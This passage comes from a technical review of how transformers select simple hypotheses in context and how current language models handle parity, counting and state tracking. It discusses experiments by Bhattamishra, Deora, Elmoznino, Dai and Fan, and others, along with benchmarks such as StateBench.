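When Bhattamishra and colleagues started every training prompt with a teaching sequence, transformers labelled all later strings correctly. This worked even for sparse parity, where the teaching sequence has one string for each relevant bit, with a 1 at that position and 0s elsewhere. These strings identify the relevant bits, so the transformer only had to compute their parity.

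Transformers trained on conjunctions without teaching sequences could not take advantage of these sequences later, and needed more examples than a sequence contained to learn the rule. Transformers trained only with teaching sequences did badly on ordinary prompts. A transformer trained on an equal mixture did nearly as well as possible on both kinds of prompt, using whichever method suited the one it was given.

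### Pretrained models on the same tasks

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested whether training on text produces similar abilities by freezing a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and training only new input and output layers. The model did better than nearest neighbour on conjunctions, though much worse than a fully trained transformer. It also learned the nearest-neighbour rule almost perfectly, and eight to ten of its attention heads attended mostly to the label of the most similar earlier string. A frozen transformer with random weights did little better than chance, so GPT-2 must have learned this mechanism from text.

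GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B were also given written prompts containing bit strings and labels. All three did at least as well as nearest neighbour on conjunctions and majorities of up to 7 bits. With 15 bits, only GPT-4 did slightly better than nearest neighbour. On parity, the models did better than chance and about as well as nearest neighbour.

Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that the models must have learned from the prompt, because there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of 7 bits, too many for all of them to have appeared in training. But they drew the test functions from much smaller classes, such as the 2,187 conjunctions of 7 bits and the majority functions, of which there are at most 128. The models still needed the examples to tell which function was in use, but they could have been choosing among kinds of rule they had seen in training.

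### Why the simpler hypothesis can win

Bayesian reasoning can favour a simple hypothesis without any explicit penalty for complexity. Suppose a coin comes up heads 5 times in 10 tosses. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The other is that it has some unknown bias p, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely in advance. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of 10 tosses with probability 1/1,024. For the coin of unknown bias, we have to average over p:

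∫₀¹ pʰ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʰ dp = h!(10 − h)!/11!, where h is the number of heads

| Heads | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | Fair coin, by a factor of 2.7 |
| 7 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,320 | Fair coin, by a factor of 1.3 |
| 8 | 1/1,024 | 1/495 | Unknown bias, by a factor of 2.1 |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 | Unknown bias, by a factor of 9.3 |

The second hypothesis includes the fair coin as a special case, so it can always fit the tosses at least as well. But it also has to allow for every other result, so it gives each number of heads from 0 to 10 the same probability, 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The fair coin gives 5 heads a probability of 25 per cent and 9 heads only 1 per cent, so it assigns a higher probability than the second hypothesis only when the result is close to even. This is still the case with 7 heads, even though a bias of 0.7 would fit that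 result better than a fair coin.

A Bayesian learner can average the predictions of both hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. If both were equally likely at first, the fair coin has a probability of 56 per cent after 7 heads. The probability that the next flip is heads is ½ under the fair coin and ⅔ under the other hypothesis, so the weighted average is 57 per cent.

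### Simple sources that could be complex ones

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers behave like this. They trained transformers on sequences from random Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last few symbols. They depend on the last symbol in an order-1 chain and on the last three in an order-3 chain. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols don't affect the probabilities.

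Half the training sequences came from order-1 chains and half from order-3 chains, and every sequence used a new chain. Deora and colleagues then compared the transformer's predictions on new sequences with predictions from two ways of counting. The order-1 method counts which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the last symbol. The order-3 method counts only those that followed earlier occurrences of the last three symbols together. The transformer's predictions were close to the order-1 method's on order-1 sequences and to the order-3 method's on order-3 sequences.

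For a long sequence X of length T with V possible symbols, the Bayesian support for order s is approximately:

log p(X | s) ≈ (log-probability of X under the best-fitting chain of order s) − ½ · Vˢ · (V − 1) · log T

The second term is a penalty for the number of probabilities the chain has to specify. With three symbols and T = 300, it is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3. If the source really has order 1, the order-3 chain fits only slightly better, so order 1 wins. If the source has order 3, the advantage in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the penalty, which grows only with log T. (The formula exaggerates the gap at this length, because each of the 27 possible three-symbol contexts occurs only about 11 times, but an exact calculation would also favour order 1.)

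The second experiment used linear functions of d numbers. In half the prompts, the simple ones, only the first d/2 numbers affected the label. With d = 20 and 15 examples, a function of the first 10 numbers fits a simple prompt exactly, but so do infinitely many functions of all 20. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the 10-number function than to those of the 20-number function with the smallest weights. A function of all 20 numbers would almost never produce 15 labels that 10 weights can fit exactly, so a Bayesian learner would be practically certain that the simple class was right.

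Transformers also distinguished a simple grammar from a more complex one that included it. LSTMs could also infer the order of a Markov chain, but they needed to be much larger.

A transformer trained on orders 1 and 3 did not always find the right rule for other orders. On order-4 sequences, it used the order-3 method. On order-2 sequences, its predictions did not clearly match the counts for any order, although an order-3 chain can represent an order-2 source perfectly. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) says the mechanism by which transformers select the correct rule is an open question.

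### A small test of GPT-4

Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 labelled strings of 5 to 7 bits. In one kind of prompt, both the first bit and the majority of three other bits gave the right label for every example. The two rules disagreed on the final string, which GPT-4 usually labelled according to the first bit.

In the other kind of prompt, the labels followed the majority and always differed from the first bit. GPT-4 now tended to give the majority's answer, which Deora and colleagues take as a sign that it can use the complex rule when it has to. But "give the opposite of the first bit" also fits all the examples, and it gives the same answer as the majority on the final string because the two original rules disagree there. GPT-4 may therefore have used this one-bit rule without computing a majority.

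The first bit is also unusually noticeable. A better test would vary which bit the simple rule copies and include examples that rule out its opposite. The test compared only one pair of rules and used only 50 prompts for each setting, so the result is weak evidence of a general preference.

### Next-token prediction as compression

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, connect in-context learning to description length through a method called prequential coding. To store a data set, a learner predicts the first item and encodes it using that prediction. It then learns from the item, predicts the second, and so on. Anyone with the same learner can decode the data by repeating these steps. The total length is:

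L = Σ −log₂ p(next item | all earlier items)

This is also the loss that in-context learners minimise in training, apart from the choice of units. The coin example shows how it relates to Bayesian reasoning. After h heads in n tosses, the learner who doesn't know the bias predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails alternate, the probabilities it gives to the actual results are ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on. Their product over all 10 tosses is 1/2,772, the same number as in the table. The code length is therefore 11.4 bits, compared with 10 for someone who assumes a fair coin. The extra 1.4 bits come from having to learn the bias, which doesn't help when half the tosses are heads. With 9 heads, learning the bias shortens the code to 6.8 bits.

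To achieve a short code, a learner must predict well after seeing only a few examples. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that this favours simple models, because complex ones take more data to identify. The code length doesn't include the description of the learner, so a learner could achieve a short code by memorising the data. Training it on many different data sets makes this harder.

One experiment tested the idea by training two versions of the same transformer. The usual version predicted labels for new inputs, while the second predicted labels for inputs already in the prompt, so it was rewarded only for fitting the examples. Both had to compress the prompt into a short vector first, which prevented the second from simply looking up the answer. The usual version made smaller errors when there were few examples, and the two were equally good when there were many. Given 15 noisy points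 from a cubic curve, the second version fitted the noise with higher powers of x, while the usual version produced a smoother curve.

This is good evidence that predicting new items discourages overfitting. The comparison with ordinary gradient descent is less informative. A feedforward network trained from scratch on each data set did worse than the transformer when examples were scarce, but the transformer had already been trained on many data sets of the same kind, so it had in effect learned what sort of function was likely.

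The transformer also did worse than gradient descent on one task with many examples. The task was based on the game Mastermind, where the learner has to infer a hidden eight-digit code from feedback on guesses. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that a single pass through a network allows too little computation for a hard problem, whereas gradient descent can run for as long as necessary. GPT-4 did worse still, with less accurate predictions than a baseline that used only how often each kind of feedback had occurred.

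A related trade-off applies when a model learns by updating its weights. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data it leaves unexplained. A complex rule takes longer to describe, but with enough data its better predictions can make up for the extra length. In their experiments, as the amount of data grew, neural networks changed which features they used in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

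### Does the preference come from the training mixture?

The Bayesian account needs no explicit penalty for complexity, but it does need prior probabilities, which the experimenters set when they choose the training prompts. For example, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained a transformer on two classes of function over 16 symbols arranged in a circle. The first class contains rotations, which move every symbol the same number of places. The second contains every one-to-one function on the symbols. If the prompt shows 3 → 8 and 10 → 15, both symbols move 5 places. A rotation that maps 3 to 8 must also map 10 to 15, but a random one-to-one function that starts the same way does so only 1 time in 15.

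| Pairs consistent with a rotation | Support for a rotation over a random one-to-one function | Probability of a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 to 1 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 210 to 1 | 99.5% |
| 4 | 2,730 to 1 | 99.96% |

Half the training prompts used one of the 16 rotations, and the other half used one of about 21 trillion one-to-one functions. Any given rotation was therefore more than a trillion times as common as any other one-to-one function. A learner that reproduced these frequencies would strongly prefer rotations, even if it had no bias of its own.

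The preference should disappear if simple functions are not a separate category in the training mixture, and it did when Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-2 or only on order-3 chains. Given an order-1 sequence, these transformers still counted two- or three-symbol contexts. Transformers trained only on functions of all d numbers also failed to favour the simpler fit. A Bayesian learner would do the same, because a function drawn at random from the complex class is almost never simple. The objection therefore holds for the main result, since these experiments show that transformers can learn to weigh hypotheses by their frequency and fit, not that they prefer simple hypotheses regardless of training.

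Some results suggest an additional bias in what transformers learn first in training. When Deora and colleagues varied the share of order-1 sequences from 10 to 90 per cent, transformers learned the order-1 method even when it was rarely useful. When order-1 sequences dominated, the order-3 method became hard to learn, and transformers tended to treat order-3 sequences as order-1. A 9 to 1 mixture does not justify this for long sequences, because their evidence for the right order far outweighs such a prior. Larger batches, which contain more order-3 sequences, reduced the problem. Very narrow transformers also learned only the order-1 method. The simpler method therefore seems easier to learn, perhaps because it has to match only one symbol instead of three.

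A transformer's prior may also differ from the mixture of tasks it was trained on. Elmoznino and colleagues cite Raventós and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on a limited but sufficiently diverse set of tasks behaved as if other tasks were possible too. This kind of difference favours a broader range of hypotheses rather than simpler ones.

### When the simple rule is hard to see

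Dalal and colleagues could calculate the ideal prediction for every prompt and measure how close a transformer came to it. In one experiment, they used functions that swap the symbols in pairs, so that if 3 goes to 8 then 8 goes to 3. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters matched the uncertainty of the ideal prediction to within about 0.01 bits. It also learned to distinguish these functions from ones that move symbols in cycles of three. Neither class contains the other, so the transformer was not just choosing the smaller of two nested classes.

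Rotations were harder. When the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15, with the same meaning in every prompt, the transformer learned to recognise rotations, with an average error of 0.12 bits. When Dalal and colleagues shuffled the meanings for each prompt and gave the new order at the start, the error was 1.28 bits and the transformer did not learn to recognise rotations. A network with over 100 times as many parameters also failed. With unfamiliar symbols whose meanings stayed the same, the error was only 0.009 bits.

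All these versions give equally strong evidence for a rotation, so an ideal Bayesian learner would do equally well on them. But a transformer has to do arithmetic on positions in the circle to recognise that 3 → 8 and 10 → 15 are the same shift. It can learn that arithmetic for symbols with fixed meanings, but when the meanings change, it must first look up each symbol's position. Swaps need no arithmetic, because the transformer only has to check whether the reversed pair has appeared. Whether a transformer chooses a simple hypothesis therefore depends on whether it can recognise that the examples fit it.

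Dalal and colleagues gave similar tasks to frontier language models. The models correctly became more confident in the structured rule as examples accumulated, but their calibration error was about 55 times that of the transformer trained for the purpose. This figure is approximate because the researchers could see only the five most likely tokens, or had to estimate probabilities from a few samples.

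### Asking language models for the simplest explanation

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked models to state their hypotheses in words. Each problem describes an invented set of categories with some facts missing, followed by observations that the missing facts would explain. Suppose the problem says that rats and squirrels are rodents, and several individual rats and squirrels turn out to be mammals. "All rodents are mammals" explains everything. So do "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together, but that takes two hypotheses instead of one. (The real problems use made-up category names, so models can't rely on what they know about animals.)

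An answer's simplicity score is the average number of times its explanation uses each hypothesis, divided by the same average for the intended answer. In one example, the intended answer has three hypotheses and uses each three times, for an average of 3. A longer answer has five hypotheses and uses them 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, for an average of 2, so its score is ⅔. An answer that fails to explain every observation gets 0.

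The revised version of the paper covers seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3. With one missing fact and the shallowest set of categories, every model gave the intended answer more than 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell as categories became more deeply nested, and fell sharply when several facts were missing. In most cases, models could still explain all the observations but did not find the simplest explanation. Worked examples in the prompt and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers helped only moderately.

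The models may have failed here despite preferring simple hypotheses, because finding the smallest set of hypotheses requires a search. A model could stop at the first explanation that works, even if it would choose a simpler one when shown both. Asking models to choose between two complete explanations would test the preference separately from the search. If they chose the simpler one, that preference could still come from the training data, which includes many explanations written by people, who usually prefer short ones.

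## Parity, counting and state tracking in current language models

A language model can answer a parity question in a single pass, write out its reasoning first, or write a program and have a computer run it. Results from one condition are weak evidence about the others because the task differs. A model that reasons can work through the string one bit at a time, while a model that uses code only has to give a program the right bits.

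### Parity in a single pass

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the parity of short bit strings, with no reasoning before the answer. The model was right for every string of up to four bits but wrongly labelled 11000 odd.

Sato uses such errors to define a zero-error horizon. For a fixed model, task and prompt:

zero-error horizon = the largest n for which the model solves every problem of size n or less

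The model always gives its most likely output, so the results don't depend on random sampling. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 4 for parity, 10 for checking whether brackets balance, and 126 for multiplication, where size means the larger of the two numbers. It gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414.

GPT-5.2's horizon of 4 means that it got all 30 strings of one to four bits right, which a guesser would do about once in a billion attempts. A single error among the 32 five-bit strings is enough to limit the horizon to 4, so its accuracy at that length may still have been high.

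This makes the measure unstable. A model that was right on 99 per cent of strings at every length would have a 54 per cent chance of getting through length 5 without an error and about a one in a billion chance of getting through length 10. The horizon also depends on the wording of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-14B on multiplication, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts. Sato sees the instability as useful in a safety check, which should react to rare errors, but it makes the horizon a poor measure of how well a model computes parity in general.

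Altabaa and colleagues measured the accuracy of five models on longer strings. They turned reasoning off in GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fifth model, GPT-4o mini (July 2024), has no reasoning mode. Each prompt contained a description of the task in words, three solved 12-bit examples and a new string of 8 to 128 bits to label. None of the models passed, which required labelling at least 95 per cent of the 128-bit strings correctly.

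### Parity after reasoning

When Altabaa and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same prompts with a medium amount of reasoning, it solved most of their tasks at every length up to 128. The exceptions they list are bracket matching, binary addition and the AND of three named bits, so it solved parity at all these lengths.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, went up to 500 bits. They tested five open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were parity, adding a list of numbers, checking brackets and looking up an item in a list. They modelled the chance of a correct answer at size n as:

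p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the chance at size zero, p∞ is the level accuracy approaches for very large problems, and ν sets how quickly it gets there. A larger ν means the model can handle longer problems.

On every task, ν grew more slowly than the number of parameters. For addition, it rose 14-fold, from about 26 in the smallest model to 364 in the largest, which had 47 times as many parameters. We would expect accuracy to decline exponentially if every step had the same small chance of going wrong. If so, the error rate per number fell from 3.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent. In parity, a second error cancels the first, so accuracy should fall towards 50 per cent rather than zero.

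Reasoning thus extends the range of lengths a model can handle but does not make it unlimited. These models date from 2025, so their limits probably don't apply to newer ones. But a newer model can still fail on short inputs after reasoning. In January 2026, Sato found that GPT-5.2-Thinking often called an 11-character string of brackets balanced, though no string of odd length can be. This was an informal trial in the web interface, and the answers varied between attempts.

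### Counting identical items

Computing parity requires only the last binary digit of a count. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested whether models can produce the whole count. They showed each model a sequence of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time.

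One study tested 205 models, some of them both with and without reasoning, on sequences of up to 3,000 items. Every measurement that gave a clear result showed a limited capacity, with a median of 50 items and a maximum of 627. Two of the newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had capacities of 317 and 89. Accuracy typically stayed close to perfect and then collapsed over a narrow range of lengths. Across release years, the median capacity rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold.

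Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They attribute this result to the lack of landmarks in a row of identical letters. The note "17 so far" doesn't help because the model can't tell which letter was the 17th. A model following a series of moves, by contrast, can write "after the third move, the ball is in the left cup" and find the third move again.

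The same models gained much more from reasoning when their notes could refer to something. Of 13 models that tracked four objects through a series of swaps, 12 improved with reasoning. The median gain was 4.6-fold, compared with 1.07-fold for counting. Having something to refer to may also explain why reasoning helps with parity. In a random string of 128 bits, a given run of 14 bits has less than a 1 per cent chance of occurring again, so a model can find its place by matching the bits it copied most recently.

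The lack of landmarks can't be the whole explanation. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the sequence, which also requires a model to keep its place, and both could copy more items than they could count, up to a few hundred. A model that can copy 100 identical items could in principle number them as it goes. Results also varied widely around the median. Among the open models that Dai and Fan studied more closely, reasoning raised one model's capacity by 113 per cent and lowered another's by 40 per cent, because the second model recounted the items in groups until it ran out of tokens.

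Low-sensitivity bias makes no direct prediction about this test, because there is only one sequence of identical items for each length and so there are no symbols to flip. But a limit on counting would also affect parity and majority, since a model could compute either by counting the ones.

### What happens to the count inside the model

A model may give the wrong number because it never counted correctly, or because it computed the right count but did not output it. Researchers can look for the count with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the model's internal vectors, with the weights fitted to predict the true count.

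Dai and Fan found that such a probe could read the count at every depth they checked in six open models. In early layers, the probe's reading, rounded to a whole number, was correct 69 to 96 per cent of the time. When the true count exceeded a model's counting capacity, the early-layer reading still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the last-layer reading fell.

A probe can detect information that the model does not use, so Dai and Fan also edited the internal vectors. Changing the count at the final position had almost no effect on the answer. Shifting it at all the item positions in the middle layers changed the answer, but only in three of the six models. In another test, they replaced the vectors for the last 8 to 12 items with those from a sequence of a different length. One model then continued counting exactly from the other sequence's total in 10 of 13 cases. Two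 other models did so in fewer than half.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, studied shorter lists of different items. They gave seven open models, most of them released in 2024, the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. If long inputs simply blurred the count, the models should have made similar mistakes. They did not:

- **Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 27B** often gave an even number for a list of odd length. On lists of common words, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen was right for every list of 10 items but only 5 per cent of lists of 11.
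- **OLMo 2** gave a few middling numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11, far too often.
- **Llama 3.1** usually gave too low a number.

When a model was wrong, a linear probe could still recover the true count 85 to 96 per cent of the time. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the error arises late, when the models turn the count into an answer. Changing the output of one late layer corrected 20 to 25 per cent of Qwen's errors on odd lengths but under 6 per cent of Gemma's, although both models made the same kind of error. In Qwen, the change also introduced more errors than it corrected.

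All seven models are transformers, yet they fail in different ways on the same lists. This suggests that the errors don't all come from one bias of the architecture.

### Following swapped objects

In state tracking, the order of events can matter as well as their number. Suppose three cups stand in the order A, B, C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. Each rearrangement is called a permutation, and the task is to work out the combined effect of a series of them.

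Tracking five or more objects through a series of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Ordinary transformers fall within TC⁰, where the number of layers is fixed. Most theorists believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If so, as Merrill and colleagues (2024) pointed out, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through arbitrarily long series in a single pass. This limit concerns very long series and does not apply to a model that writes intermediate steps.

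Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined how transformers handle series they can manage. They trained language models to output the arrangement of the objects after every permutation. To see how the models did it, they used linear probes and swapped internal vectors between runs on different inputs. The models consistently learned one of two methods:

- **Combining in pairs:** one layer works out the joint effect of each pair of neighbouring permutations, the next layer combines the pairs into fours, and so on. Eight permutations take three layers and 1,000 take about ten.
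- **Parity first:** the model works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. It then finds the right one among the rest by combining in pairs.

The models showed no sign of going through the permutations one by one. The method a model learned varied by chance between training runs. Models that used parity first were sometimes less reliable on long sequences.

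These models used parity as a shortcut, although transformers usually struggle to learn it. The training probably made parity easier to learn because the models received the correct arrangement after every permutation, much as aligned answers helped Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers learn it.

Pretrained models without such training can fail on much shorter series. When Dai and Fan made Gemma 4 26B answer immediately, it lost track of the objects after three or more swaps, although it could still report the last swap correctly. They used four objects and few swaps, so the theoretical limit does not explain the failure.

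### State tracking in the newest models

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests four models from 2026 that it describes as reasoning models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In its benchmark, StateBench, a model receives a list of variables and a series of up to 64,000 changes to them, and must report their final values.

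| Kind of change | Example | Sensitivity | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a constant | x is 4 and never changes | Low | Strong |
| Overwriting a value | x is 4, later x becomes 2 | Low | Strong |
| Updating a value from itself | x becomes x + 5 | High | Chance level on long inputs |
| Swapping two variables | x and y trade values | High | Chance level on long inputs |

Accuracy on the two harder kinds of problem fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A problem's sensitivity here is the number of steps at which changing a variable could change the final result.

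Length alone can't explain the gap, because all four versions of a problem have the same number of variables and the same positions for the changes. This makes StateBench the best evidence that sensitive tasks are harder for current models. But the answers to the low-sensitivity versions also depend on fewer steps. When new values keep overwriting a variable, a model only has to look up the last one, whereas with repeated additions or swaps it has to follow a chain of changes. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of sensitivity from that of the number of steps.

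The paper also measures the sensitivity of real Python functions from a test of code understanding. Sensitivity was very low for many functions and very high for many others, with fewer in between, so highly sensitive tasks occur in ordinary programming as well as in puzzles.

(Another result in the paper qualifies Grazzi and colleagues' rule that linear recurrent networks need negative or complex eigenvalues to compute parity. That proof assumes exact multiplication. By exploiting rounding, a network without such eigenvalues can tell whether a string of identical symbols has an even length.)

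*EnvSimBench* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a more practical task, in which a language model has to simulate how an environment responds to an action. It tested seven models with reasoning on, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models gave the right configuration 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the action left the state unchanged, but only 19 to 25 per cent of the time when it changed the state. A program that always repeated the old configuration would score 100 per cent on the unchanged cases, so the high scores mean little on their own. The low scores show that even recent models often get a change of state wrong after reasoning.

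### Using code

Finding the parity of a string takes one line of Python, so a model that can run code should have little trouble with it. Sato notes that a model with a calculator could have an unlimited zero-error horizon for multiplication, but tested models without tools, partly because a tool does not guarantee a right answer. The model may not use the tool when a problem seems too easy to need it, or may make a mistake when it uses the result.

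A model that counts items with code can also make mistakes when copying the input into the program. In Dai and Fan's copying test, models wrote the sequence into a tool call, and the copies contained errors beyond a few hundred identical items. Even a correct program would then count the wrong sequence. This problem disappears if the program can read the original text from a file.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that extended reasoning eventually fails on long state-tracking tasks and that models need to hand the work to tools. It tested twelve models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on tasks ranging from permutation puzzles to locating bugs across several files. Results obtained with tools do not show whether a network has a low-sensitivity bias, because the network no longer computes the sensitive function itself.

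### Do these failures show a low-sensitivity bias?

Language models fail at parity in a single pass, as a low-sensitivity bias would predict. But the bias also predicts that they will do better on less sensitive functions. The table compares four of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks at 128 bits or symbols. They trained the small transformers from scratch for each task.

| Task | Average sensitivity | Small transformers | Language models without reasoning |
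|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? | Close to 0 | Passed | Passed |
| Which symbol is at a given position? | About 1 | Passed | Failed |
| Majority | About 9 | Passed | Failed |
| Parity | 128 | Failed | Failed |

Sensitivity predicts the results of the small transformers in this table but not those of the language models. The language models did well on lookups and majority only when the input was short. They succeeded robustly on only two tasks, the first one and checking whether a particular edge appears in a graph, and both require only noticing whether one item is present. The small transformers did not learn the graph task from final answers alone, so neither kind of model is simply a weaker version of the other.

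Poor counting would explain the failures on both majority and parity. In a random string of 128 bits, the number of ones is usually within six of 64. If a model solves majority by estimating the number of ones and comparing it with 64, its estimate must typically be accurate to within about one. Parity requires the exact number. A model that cannot count reliably beyond around 50 items would fail both tests, regardless of how easily it learns sensitive functions in training. Failing at parity is therefore weak evidence of a low-sensitivity bias in a pretrained model.

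Tokenisation, the way a model's input is cut into pieces, could be another cause. A model may receive 11000 as two pieces, such as 110 and 00, and would need to have learned how many ones each contains. But Altabaa and colleagues put spaces between the bits, which should keep each bit in its own piece, and the models still failed. Ait Hou and colleagues tested seven models on lists of common words and lists of random letters and digits. All seven counted the random items more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though these took about four times as many tokens each. Tokenisation may still contribute to particular errors.

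Training data is a more plausible reason for the difference between small transformers and language models. A small transformer is trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled strings for a single task. The language models were given three solved examples, and few texts on the web are likely to include a 128-bit string along with its majority bit. Sato's results for multiplication suggest that familiarity matters most in small models. In Qwen2.5, the correlation between accuracy and frequency in web text fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. Later stages of training also matter. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen's preference for even numbers was present after pretraining and grew stronger with instruction tuning.

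The format of the prompt can change a result greatly. On StateBench, small pretrained models were almost perfect at recalling constants in one format and close to chance when the same problem described cells in a spreadsheet. In Dai and Fan's tests, one model could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Across 16 models and 11 formats, however, differences between models explained 77 per cent of the variation in capacity, and the format itself only 6 per cent. Format therefore matters much less for ranking models that differ widely than for any single score. Altabaa and colleagues used one wording per task, so some of the failures they report might not occur with another.

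Fine-tuning could remove several of these differences. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model to answer in a single pass, one on majority and the other on parity, with the same number of examples, string length and format. If the first copy soon learned majority but the second never learned parity, unfamiliarity with the task could not explain the difference. That result would be much better evidence that pretrained models share the bias of small transformers.
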